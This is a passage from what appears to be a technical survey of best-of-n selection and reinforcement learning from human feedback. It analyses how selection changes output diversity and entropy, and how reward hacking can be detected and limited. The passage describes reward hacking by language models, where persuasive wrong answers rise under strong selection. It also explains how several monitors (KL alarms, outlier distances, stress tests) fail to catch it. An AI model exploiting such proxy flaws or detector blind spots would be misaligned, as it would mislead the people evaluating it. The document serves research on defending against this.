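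Another approach counts unseen n-grams, which are short word sequences absent from a comparison text. (Here n is the length of the sequence, not the number of draws.) *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by McCoy and colleagues (2023) that used the model's training text for the comparison. To study selection, a developer would use a large sample of the reference model's outputs instead. Even a fresh output from that model would contain some sequences missing from the sample, so the count would not start at zero. If 20% of five-word sequences are normally unseen, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between outputs, a correlation of 0.05 between this share and the proxy score changes the average under best-of-4 by about 0.3 percentage points.

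The distance from an output to the nearest reference output, usually measured between numerical representations of their meaning, behaves the same way. If the comparison set includes the draws that best-of-n selected from, the nearest reference output is the selected output itself and the distance is always zero. With a separate comparison set, the right baseline is the distance from a fresh reference output to that set. If 1% of fresh outputs lie beyond some distance from the set, at most 3.9% of best-of-4 outputs do.

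### Entropy

The entropy of a distribution is its average surprise, and it measures how widely the distribution spreads its probability. Write p for an output's reference probability and q = w·p for its probability after selection. Since log q = log p + log w,

entropy after selection = average surprise of the selected outputs under the reference model − KL

The change in entropy follows Price's equation with a non-zero second term. Reweighting changes each output's surprise by −log w, and the average of −log w over the selected outputs is minus the KL divergence. The change in entropy is therefore Cov(w, −log p) − KL.

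If the selected outputs are on average as surprising to the reference model as unselected ones, best-of-4 lowers entropy by its KL divergence from that model, which is 0.64 nats. Over a 300-token output, that is 0.002 nats per token. The drop nearly halves the effective number of outputs, which is the exponential of the entropy. But at 1 nat per token, there are effectively e^300 outputs to begin with, and half of that is still more than anyone could sample.

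The covariance can easily be larger than the KL divergence. If total surprise has a standard deviation of 30 nats across outputs, a correlation of ±0.05 makes the covariance ±1.7 nats at n = 4. Entropy could then rise by 1.1 nats if the proxy tends to prefer outputs that are less likely under the reference model, or fall by 2.3 nats if it tends to prefer more likely ones.

In a small reinforcement learning update, the covariance term also dominates. With λ = 1/β as before, the KL divergence is proportional to λ², whereas the covariance is proportional to λ:

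change in entropy ≈ −λ·Cov(log p, reward)

*No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the same relation for a single training step. Entropy falls when likelier outputs earn more reward and rises when rarer ones do. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for single tokens. Rewarding a token that was already likely concentrates probability, while rewarding a rare token from a correct output spreads it out.

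The approximation predicts real training poorly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared measured entropy changes with the covariance between token log-probability and advantage, which is how much better than average an output did. The rank correlations were generally small. The paper's proposed explanation is that the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while actual training uses a different optimiser. The small correlations mean that developers cannot reliably predict entropy from rewards alone, but they are not evidence against the exact identity, which uses the weights that training actually produced.

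Entropy often falls substantially over a long training run. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many common reinforcement learning algorithms lower entropy during training, and that even details such as numerical precision affect the result.

### Exact repeats

The chance that two independent outputs are identical is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σp², which becomes Σp²·w² after selection. If an output's proxy rank is unrelated to its probability, and no single output is common enough to cause ties, w² averages n²/(2n − 1) in this sum. Selection therefore makes repeats more frequent by that factor, which is 2.3 at n = 4, 8.3 at n = 16 and 32 at n = 64.

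This relative change is much larger than the change in entropy, but it is often hard to detect. Two independent 300-token answers almost never match, even when selection makes a match 2.3 times as likely. The effect is measurable with shorter answers. If one pair in 1,000 matched before selection, about 2.3 pairs in 1,000 match under best-of-4. The factor is smaller when a few answers are very common, because repeats were already frequent. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, two answers match half the time before selection, so the match rate can at most double.

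### One output per prompt or many

Entropy and repeats describe many outputs for the same prompt, but evaluators often collect one output for each of many prompts and measure the diversity of the whole collection. Most of that diversity can come from the prompts, since an answer about tax law differs from one about sourdough whatever the selection method.

Suppose differences between prompts account for 90% of the average squared distance between outputs, and variation among answers to the same prompt accounts for the other 10%. If selection halves that variation without changing the average answer to each prompt, diversity across the collection falls by only 5%. A user who asks one question many times would notice the narrowing, but a diversity score computed from one answer per question would barely change.

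### When there are only a few meanings

The entropy calculation gives a small loss per token because a long answer can be worded in many ways. A set of two or three meanings has much less entropy to lose. The next table applies best-of-n to the three-answer example and compares the entropy of the three kinds of answer with the entropy of the full text. It assumes that answers are 300 tokens long, that no two have the same score, and that their average log-probability under the reference model is the same after selection as before.

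| n | Correct | Entropy of the three kinds (nats) | Chance that two answers are of the same kind | Loss of full-text entropy per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.80 | 49% | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.54 | 72% | 0.001 |
| 8 | 72% | 0.59 | 60% | 0.004 |
| 16 | 52% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.006 |
| 64 | 7% | 0.26 | 86% | 0.011 |

Diversity of meaning changes a lot here, but it is a poor guide to quality. It falls as accuracy rises to its peak, then recovers as accuracy declines. At n = 16, two answers are of the same kind almost exactly as often as before selection, although persuasive wrong answers are 12 times as common. Diversity and accuracy fall together only at large n.

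*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people's opinions differ on two outputs, RLHF greatly over-represents the majority's choice. Suppose the reference model gives both outputs equal probability and 60% of people prefer the first. A standard reward model scores the first output higher by log(0.6/0.4). With β = 0.1, the top of the paper's typical range, the exact optimum multiplies the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, so the model produces the first output 98% of the time. The KL divergence of this change is 0.61 nats, almost the same as that of best-of-4. A change of this size would be undetectable if it were spread over the wording of a 300-token answer, but here it nearly eliminates the minority's choice.

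One response is to measure diversity by outputs' scores instead of their wording. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) scores each output on several separate criteria and takes the average distance between the lists of scores. By this measure, outputs that all make the same trade-off among the criteria have very low diversity, even if their wording varies.

### Diversity after each stage of training

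If this account is right, selecting from a model's own outputs should usually change diversity less than training on text from elsewhere. Some developers publicly release a copy of their model after each training stage, which allows a rough test. The usual stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. The model learns entirely from its own outputs only in the last stage.

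Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per prompt. Their main statistic was the average distance between sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Model line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
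|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its diversity when it was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models. Those examples came from outside the model, so training on them isn't reweighting. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all of its diversity.

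Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, found a steadier loss of diversity in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the same family. They used a separate language model to measure how surprising the last of ten answers to a prompt is after the other nine. They then multiplied this by a measure of coherence so that random text does not score as diverse. Scores can be compared only within each set of prompts.

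| Stage | AlpacaEval prompts | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Diversity fell at every stage, but reinforcement learning accounted for only 2.5% of the total drop on the first set of prompts and 5% on the second.

Both results fit the prediction, but neither is a strong test of it. Most of these models had already lost much of their diversity before reinforcement learning began. RL-Zero avoids this problem, but its versions answered only 50–61% of GSM8K questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, so training may not have selected very strongly on that task. The averages also include some large changes, such as on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line, the largest loss at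 any single stage other than SFT.

Ordinary preference training can move these statistics. Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text and then applied RLHF, which reduced diversity in both wording and meaning, according to the summary by Shypula and colleagues. Karouzos and colleagues add that diversity fell across different inputs as well as among outputs for the same input. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, also found that RLHF lowered diversity in most of their tests on open-ended conversation. The small changes in the Olmo models, by contrast, come from a kind of reinforcement learning that bases rewards mostly on whether an answer passes a check.

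### Narrowing among correct answers

Outputs also become less diverse when a model gives fewer wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity separately among correct outputs. On mathematics, 57–64% of the total drop in diversity remained after they excluded wrong answers, compared with less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

Exact reweighting by a pass-or-fail reward leaves the diversity of correct answers unchanged, so the narrowing in mathematics must have another cause. The SFT examples are the most obvious candidate, but reinforcement learning could also contribute, because real parameter updates favour some correct answers over others.

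Pan and colleagues argue that a model can satisfy the RLHF objective itself by concentrating on a narrow set of high-reward answers. But the exact optimum narrows the range of answers only where the reward model scores them differently, even if people would consider them equally good.

### Statistics that disagree about the same models

Different diversity statistics can move in opposite directions. On creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's wording became more varied while its stories became more similar. An index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge also rated the Think model's stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

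Shypula and colleagues compared models trained on preferences with otherwise similar models that had only been through SFT. They measured the differences in standard deviations:

| Diversity statistic | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Syntax | −1.30 | not measured |
| Content, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Content, taking quality into account | +0.77 | +1.54 |

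For programs, two outputs count as different in the last row only if they behave differently when run, and two broken programs never count as different. Preference training raised this figure mainly by producing more working programs. Among working programs, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more often.

So a developer could report that preference training had increased or decreased diversity, depending on the statistic. The developer also can't tell from a fall in diversity whether the remaining answers are good. Karouzos and colleagues found that outputs on GSM8K became nearly uniform and were mostly right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the majority answer of 16 did worse than a single answer because the models had converged on the misconception.

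### When the statistics do move

A statistic moves substantially when the proxy correlates with what the statistic measures. *No Free Lunch* considers the extreme case of rewarding a model for outputs to which it already assigns high probability. The covariance between log-probability and reward is then strongly positive, and entropy falls with every update.

Length is a more common link, as in the legal-reasoning run. A change in length can look like a change in diversity unless the comparison corrects for it. Longer texts reuse common words more, so the share of distinct words falls even if the content is just as varied. The average surprise per character also tends to fall as an answer goes on, so Khoriaty and colleagues cut all the answers to a prompt to the same length before comparing them.

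The earlier limits are looser under strong selection. Mroueh proves that average reward can rise by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations when the reward's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the same limit applies to other statistics. For best-of-n, this limit is 1.1 standard deviations at n = 4, 2.5 at n = 64 and 3.4 at n = 1,000, so a statistic closely tied to the proxy can move a long way.

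Long training can change a behaviour a lot even if the reward doesn't directly score it. Soubki and colleagues trained a 500-million-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In separate runs, the suggestions were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, but a model that can't do the arithmetic benefits from following one that is right half the time.

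In a separate test after 100 updates, the models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the other runs, suggestions had almost no effect by the end. Adding up the covariances across updates reproduced the final change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion.

A general novelty statistic would probably not have helped much in detecting this. Each answer was a single letter from A to D, so none looked unusual. A test written for this behaviour showed it clearly by changing the suggestion and checking whether the answer changed too.

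The covariance formula can't forecast such changes by itself, because it describes each update after the fact and the correlation between a behaviour and the reward can change during training. In the experiment with internal features, the features that correlated with reward at the start moved quickly, then levelled off after three to five steps, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving.

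### Measurements on best-of-n outputs

Most of the evidence above comes from trained models, where selection is mixed with other changes. A direct test would measure novelty, diversity and true quality on the same best-of-n outputs as n grows. A limited literature search found no study that does this.

The closest match is *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which studied text carrying a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies it as machine-written. It used best-of-n with a reward model to repair the damage that watermarking does to a model's behaviour. As a check on diversity, it compared the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, with and without best-of-2:

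| Model | Watermark | One draw | Best-of-2 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gumbel | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | +3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KGW | 0.1025 | 0.1056 | +3.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Gumbel | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | −5.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | KGW | 0.1230 | 0.1184 | −3.7% |

The ratio changed by less than 6% and rose as often as it fell. The paper concludes that selection preserves diversity across a dataset. But it made only four comparisons, all at n = 2 and without error bars, and a ratio computed over a whole dataset can hide narrowing among the outputs for each prompt. The ratio also depends on length, which selection may have changed.

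In other experiments in the same paper, a language model judge rated the watermarked answers more truthful with best-of-2 and best-of-4. This suggests that the statistic can stay nearly constant while quality improves. The experiments did not test whether it also stays constant while quality declines, which would require a larger n or a worse proxy. Researchers could run that test by computing novelty and diversity statistics on stored answers that already have proxy scores and known correctness, such as the 512 GSM8K answers per question that Schweisthal's team used.

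## Detecting and limiting the decline

Selection always changes a model's outputs, so detecting a change does not show that the outputs have become worse. In the three-answer example, the KL divergence rises with every extra draw, while accuracy climbs from 60% to 84% and then falls. To find out whether a system has passed its peak, a developer needs some information about true quality.

Unlabelled outputs are easy to collect, but detecting a change with them can take a larger sample than measuring the harm with labelled answers. Suppose a developer compares best-of-16 with the reference model, using a novelty score whose correlation with the weight is 0.05. By the covariance identity, the average score shifts by 0.05 × 2.69, or 0.135 standard deviations. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ standard deviations needs about 15.7/δ² outputs from each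 model, or 865 in this case. Detecting the fall in accuracy from 60% to 52% takes about 610 labelled answers from each model. The table repeats the calculation for other values of n, keeping the correlation at 0.05.

| n | Accuracy | Unlabelled outputs per model | Labelled answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 7,850 | 55 |
| 8 | 72% | 1,920 | 240 |
| 16 | 52% | 865 | 610 |
| 64 | 7% | 201 | 12 |

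The labelled answers would show an improvement over the reference model at n = 3 and n = 8, and a loss at n = 16 and n = 64. The novelty score moves in the same direction every time. A developer who already has results for n = 3 can detect the later decline more easily, because best-of-3 and best-of-16 differ by 32 percentage points, and detecting a difference that large requires only about 33 labelled answers from each.

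The labels must come from a check that rejects wrong answers even when they are persuasive. If the labellers in this example accepted every convincing answer, they would record nearly 100% accuracy at n = 16. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues made this kind of error, approving up to 70% of the wrong answers after training.

### KL divergence and reward statistics

The KL divergence can be estimated without labels by averaging the log-ratio of new to old probabilities over the trained model's outputs. But a good proxy and a bad one can produce the same value.

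Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tested whether simple statistics could reveal reward hacking in an image generator. They trained it on four reward models at once (CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP). Human experts saw damage from step 200 onwards, including over-saturated colours and vertical stripes, and attributed it to HPS. The team then generated 50 images for one prompt at each of five stages. For each reward model, they recorded the mean and standard deviation of the reward and a KL divergence from a reference distribution.

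| Training step | Mean HPS score | KL, HPS | KL, CLIP | KL, ICT | KL, HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.256 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 0.253 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| 300 | 0.245 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 0.230 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 0.224 | 19.6 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 11.3 |

Neither the means nor the standard deviations changed abruptly at step 200, and the mean HPS score fell throughout, although the experts blamed HPS for the damage. The KL divergence did jump when the damage appeared, so Ba and colleagues understate its usefulness when they conclude that such statistics are insufficient. However, it jumped for all four reward models together, so it could not be used to identify the cause. It also dropped back at step 300, when the images were still damaged, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would have gone off and then stopped. These figures come from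 a single prompt, and the training pushed gradients directly through the reward models, which can make a generator produce images it would almost never have produced before training.

Scoring the outputs with reward models not used in training was more informative. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone for 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and the ICT score by 6.2%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Disagreement like this can expose a fault in the training reward even when the outputs look ordinary, if the other reward models don't share that fault. In the three-answer example, a second reward model that also favoured persuasive wrong answers would not reveal the problem.

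The team preferred to detect damage with GPT-4o, which compared the images with examples of each known type. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. This method works when a developer already knows what the damage looks like and a judge can see it, neither of which is true of a hidden flaw in an argument.

### Outliers inside a reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual outputs by examining a reward model's internal representation instead of the text. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short vector. Training favours vectors that predict human preferences and penalises other information about the text, in order to discard features such as length when they don't help predict those preferences.

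To find outliers, the team computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors for the reference model's answers. The distance of a new answer with vector s is

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an answer's vector is from the mean of the reference vectors, counting a given displacement as larger in directions where reference answers vary little. If the reference vectors are Gaussian, D² follows a known distribution, so the developer can flag answers that are farther out than 99% of reference answers would be and use the share of flagged answers as the warning signal.

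Testing for reward hacking by an answer's distance from the reference answers requires no labels once the reward model exists. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently much further from the reference answers than others were. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in reinforcement learning and then rose sharply. In an ordinary reward model's representation, however, outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking, so a developer cannot use the test with just any reward model.

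The test is also less suited to detecting reweighting than these results suggest. GPT-4 checked for excessive caution, off-target answers and repetitive or wordy text, which tend to make an answer unusual. Persuasive wrong answers that the reference model already writes help determine μ and Σ, so the test may treat them as normal. A fault that InfoRM represents as typical can become 12 times as common without changing the share of outliers.

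### Stress tests of the evaluator

A developer can test the proxy directly by editing answers and checking how the score changes. Reformatting an answer shouldn't change its score, but making the answer wrong should lower it. This can uncover a weakness before any selection takes place, even if the outputs that exploit it aren't unusual.

*RubricRobustness* applies such edits to automatic graders that check answers against lists of expert-written criteria. It reverses statements, removes parts of an answer or pads it with irrelevant text. In the three-answer example, the equivalent test would add a hidden error to correct answers. A proxy that scored the altered answers as highly as the originals would be vulnerable to persuasive wrong answers.

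When Gui and colleagues replaced mathematics questions with a placeholder, they were also stress-testing the reward models. The share of pairs in which the right answer outscored the wrong one fell only from 81% to 79% for one model and from 74% to 70% for another, so most of their accuracy on these problems didn't depend on the question. This apparently serious weakness did not lead to a clear decline under best-of-n. A failed stress test shows that a proxy ignores something it should use. Whether selection will exploit that flaw depends on how often the reference model writes answers that the proxy misjudges because of it, and on how highly the proxy ranks those answers.

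Published detection rates for this approach need to be read with caution. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma) compares how much a score responds to superficial changes and to changes in content. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of game playing, robot control and similar tasks, it reports a precision of 78.4% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 81.7% (the share of real cases that raised an alarm). An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two figures for the same number of episodes, but for a different method that combines six detectors. Some of these detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which a developer usually can't observe. It is therefore unclear how well the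 stress test performs by itself.

The precision would also be lower where failures are rarer. In the earlier paper, 21.3% of the labelled episodes involved reward hacking. Together with the other two figures, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 6% on normal episodes. If only 4% of outputs were faulty, the detector's precision would be about 36%.

### Auditing the top of the ranking

Best-of-n depends on quality at the highest proxy ranks, so Gui and colleagues propose measuring it there. Their statistic is the average quality of outputs above some rank τ, minus the average quality of all outputs:

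excess = (average of Q(u) for u above τ) − (average of Q(u) for all u)

A negative value means the top-ranked outputs are worse than random ones. The calculation uses only ranks, so rescaling the proxy doesn't affect it. It needs a pool of outputs with proxy scores and trustworthy labels. Because it relies on labels, it can catch faults in outputs that look ordinary.

The width of the top band has to suit the value of n. In the three-answer example, 68% of the answers in the top eighth are correct, which is 8 points above average, so a developer who checked only this band would see nothing wrong. In the top sixteenth, which matters most at n = 16, only 36% are correct, and in the top hundredth none are. Detecting the shortfall in the top sixteenth takes about 67 labelled answers from that band and 67 random ones, far fewer than the 610 per model needed to compare the accuracy of best-of-16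 with that of the reference model. Fewer labels are needed because the proxy can score a large pool of unlabelled answers first, which lets the developer choose answers from the top band to label.

To test whether the audit could guide decisions, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each of their 65 pairings of task and reward model in half. They chose a limit on n using one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. The limit clearly improved results in nine of the 130 tests. The table shows how often each measure gave a higher risk to one of those nine cases than to one of the others, where chance is 50%.

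| Measure of risk | Correct ordering | Needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality in the top eighth | 98.3% | Yes |
| Low accuracy on pairs of right and wrong answers | 97.2% | Yes |
| Spread of the top proxy scores | 35.5% | No |

The audit did no better than ordinary pairwise accuracy, within sampling error. Most failures in these data came from reward models that were poor throughout the ranking, which either test detects. The audit should have a clearer advantage when a proxy does well on most pairs but fails at the top, as in the three-answer example, where the proxy orders 90% of pairs correctly. Few of the real pairings were like that, so the advantage remains mostly theoretical. The spread of the scores did poorly, which agrees with the theory, since the shape of the score distribution doesn't show which high-scoring answers are correct.

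### Capping the number of draws

The simplest way to limit selection is to use a smaller n. Even without labels, this guarantees that no kind of output becomes more than n times as common as it is in the reference model. The cap must cover all the selection in the system, including selection at every step of a task and across repeated rounds of training.

With labels, the developer can look for the best n. If average quality by rank has a single peak, the search can stop at the first extra draw that fails to help. Measuring a cap's benefit on the same labels used to choose it will tend to exaggerate that benefit, because the chosen n did well in that sample partly by luck. Gui and colleagues therefore chose each cap on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. They applied a cap only where the top four of 32 answers were worse than average, and otherwise kept n = 32.

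Across all 65 pairings, this rule raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using n = 32 (confidence interval 0.19 to 1.68). Most of the improvement came from the six code pairings with poor top-ranked answers, where the gain averaged 9.2 points. The rule left most of the other pairings unchanged. It offers no protection at values of n larger than the labelled pool.

HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, treats the strength of selection as a continuous setting and finds the point where true quality stops rising. For best-of-n, setting the derivative of average quality to zero gives

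∫₀¹ Q(u)·u^(n−1)·(1 + n·log u) du = 0

The developer estimates Q from labelled outputs and solves for n. In the three-answer example the solution is n = 3.28, close to the true peak at three draws. The same approach works for other selection rules, including one they call Best-of-Poisson, which first chooses the number of draws at random. If the number is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, an output at rank u has weight

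(1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1 − u))

A solution to the equation is guaranteed to be the best setting only if quality rises to a single peak and then falls. In the earlier example, accuracy fell and then rose again, so the equation has more than one solution. HedgeTune could settle near n = 3, with 84% accuracy, although 5,000 draws would give 99%.

### Choosing less strictly among the draws

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to exp(λ·score). A λ of 0 gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, the output distribution approaches the exponential weighting that solves the KL-penalised objective. Extra draws therefore do not keep pushing the output further up the ranking, as they do in ordinary best-of-n, and the developer controls the strength of selection through λ.

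This stops a large n from causing an unlimited shift, but the fixed distribution may still be a poor one. The developer still has to choose λ, ideally with labels. Gui and colleagues tested a version that uses proxy ranks as the scores, choosing λ on half of the prompts and measuring accuracy on the other half. It gained 0.68 points over best-of-32 on average and 9.2 points on the six poor code pairings. Its difference from the simple cap was within sampling error, so a team with enough labels to tune λ can expect much the same benefit from choosing n instead.

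### Penalising large weights

The exponential rule can still give very large weights to a few outputs with extreme scores. A penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of (weight − 1), makes such weights much more expensive. If the developer maximises the average proxy score minus β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best weight is

w(y) = max(0, 1 + (r(y) − c)/β)

where r(y) is the proxy score and c is the constant that makes the average weight 1. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, and low-scoring outputs drop out altogether.

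The penalty works because large weights are what turn a small average error into a large one. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy over the reference model's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error over the selected outputs is at most

ε·√(1 + chi-squared)

For best-of-n without ties this limit is 2.9ε at n = 16 and 22ε at n = 1,000, so more draws allow a larger error. The penalised rule can be compared with any other distribution over outputs. If C is one plus that distribution's chi-squared divergence from the reference model and β = ε/√C, applying the inequality to both distributions shows that the penalised rule's true quality is at most 2ε√C lower than that distribution's. This guarantee doesn't depend on the number of draws, which affects only how closely the system can reproduce the ideal weights.

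The guarantee can be very loose. Suppose the proxy scores plainly wrong answers 0, correct answers 1 and persuasive wrong answers 2. True quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then ε = 0.4, and C = 1/0.6 for a distribution with only correct answers. The bound allows a loss of 1.03, even though quality only ranges from 0 to 1. The rule does much better in this example, returning a correct answer 82% of the time.

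The next table compares the methods on the same example. The first column of results uses each method's best setting, which a developer could find only with labels. In the last column, selection is four times as strong, with n, μ or λ multiplied by four or β divided by four. The results for the soft rules assume many draws.

| Method | Best setting | Correct | Correct at four times the strength |
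|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 3 | 84% | 61% |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 3.0 | 80% | 59% |
| Soft best-of-n on proxy ranks | λ = 4 | 79% | 53% |
| Soft best-of-n on scores | λ = 1.1 | 71% | 16% |
| Chi-squared penalty on scores | β = 0.68 | 88% | 72% |

The chi-squared penalty does best here and loses the least accuracy when poorly tuned, but this depends on the size of the scores. If persuasive wrong answers scored 10 instead of 2, no value of β would raise accuracy above the original 60%. Best-of-3 would still reach 84%, because it uses only the order of the scores.

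Huang and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for selection among sampled outputs in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Gui and colleagues describe the method, InferenceTimePessimism, as a cautious rule whose performance does not deteriorate as the number of samples grows. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) extended it in *Best-of-Tails*. Their method estimates how heavy the upper tail of the proxy scores is and uses the estimate to choose a penalty from a family that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences, so it can select strongly in some cases and cautiously in others.

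Best-of-Tails needs no labels, so it is easier to use than the audit, but without them it cannot distinguish a heavy upper tail of excellent answers from one of errors. The 35.5% result for the spread of top scores is a reason to doubt the method, although that spread is a simpler statistic than the one Best-of-Tails uses. Gui and colleagues could not compare their cap directly with either method, because the public answer collections lacked the language models' probabilities and a common scale for the scores.

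### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Other methods try to identify the outputs whose scores deserve less trust. Miao and colleagues turn their outlier distance into a penalty during reinforcement learning, so that the model maximises

proxy score − γ·D(s)

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which assumes the worst about outputs unlike those seen before. The proof applies within InfoRM's representation, so the penalty can only be as good as that representation. Yu and colleagues, whose best-of-n experiments showed large declines, were testing a related remedy that lowers the scores of outputs unlike the typical ones.

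Adding the penalty to InfoRM helped most on prompts that test harmlessness. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred the penalised version's answers 39% of the time and the unpenalised version's 16% of the time; the rest were ties. On prompts that test helpfulness, the figures were 28% and 24%. Miao and colleagues had found little reward hacking on the helpfulness prompts with InfoRM alone, so the penalty had less to correct.

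The version with the outlier penalty beat the version with an ordinary KL penalty by 57% to 13% on the helpfulness prompts, but by only 30% to 24% on the harmlessness prompts. The KL penalty discourages every change in wording, including harmless ones, whereas the outlier penalty allows any change that InfoRM's representation doesn't capture. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons and also supplied the labels of reward hacking, so any kind of flaw it tends to miss affects both.

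### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. The developer can average the scores, use the lowest one, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement between models. If k models have errors with the same variance v and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of the error in the average is

ρ·v + (1 − ρ)·v/k

Adding models reduces only the second term. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would leave half of the original variance. Reward models trained on similar comparisons may well share many of their errors, and no way of combining the scores can correct an error that every model makes.

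Miao and colleagues trained language models against ensembles and against single reward models, and compared each with their own method, InfoRM with the outlier penalty. The table gives their method's lead on helpfulness prompts, which is its share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points. The smaller the lead, the better the competing method did.

| Language model | Lead over a single reward model | Over the average of an ensemble | Over the lowest score in an ensemble |
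|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49 | 37 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 73 | 31 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 18 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 17 | 17 |

Ensembles narrowed the gap for all four language models, which is indirect evidence that they improved on a single reward model. Using the lowest score was not consistently better than averaging the scores, and it was clearly worse with Mistral and Qwen, so extra caution about disagreement sometimes did more harm than good.

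### When the exploited outputs are familiar

Penalizing unfamiliar outputs may not prevent exploitation by reweighting, because the reference model already writes the exploited outputs, and they may be as typical as the good ones. In the three-answer example, a penalty that applies equally to persuasive wrong answers and correct answers leaves their order unchanged, and best-of-n returns the same answers as before.

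Even a filter that removes only bad answers might not help much. Suppose a developer discards the most unusual 1% of outputs before selection, and all of them are persuasive wrong answers. The share of such answers among the remaining outputs falls from 4% to 3.03%. Accuracy rises from 52% to 61% at n = 16, and from 7% to 14% at n = 64. If good answers are sometimes unusual too, the filter will also remove some of those.

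A defender of these penalties can reply that an output may be familiar to the language model but unfamiliar to the reward model, as with the very rare outputs that best-of-n selects at n = 60,000. Measuring unfamiliarity against the reward model's training data could then identify scores that deserve less trust. This defence weakens as n shrinks. At n = 16 the relevant outputs are roughly the top sixteenth of the ranking, and a reward model trained on the reference model's own outputs will have thousands of them in its training data.

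*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also attributes some errors to rare outputs, but adds that any simple score discards information, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same mark. Penalties for unfamiliarity address rare outputs but can't restore the discarded information, and a fabricated proof may resemble a valid one in every respect the reward model records.

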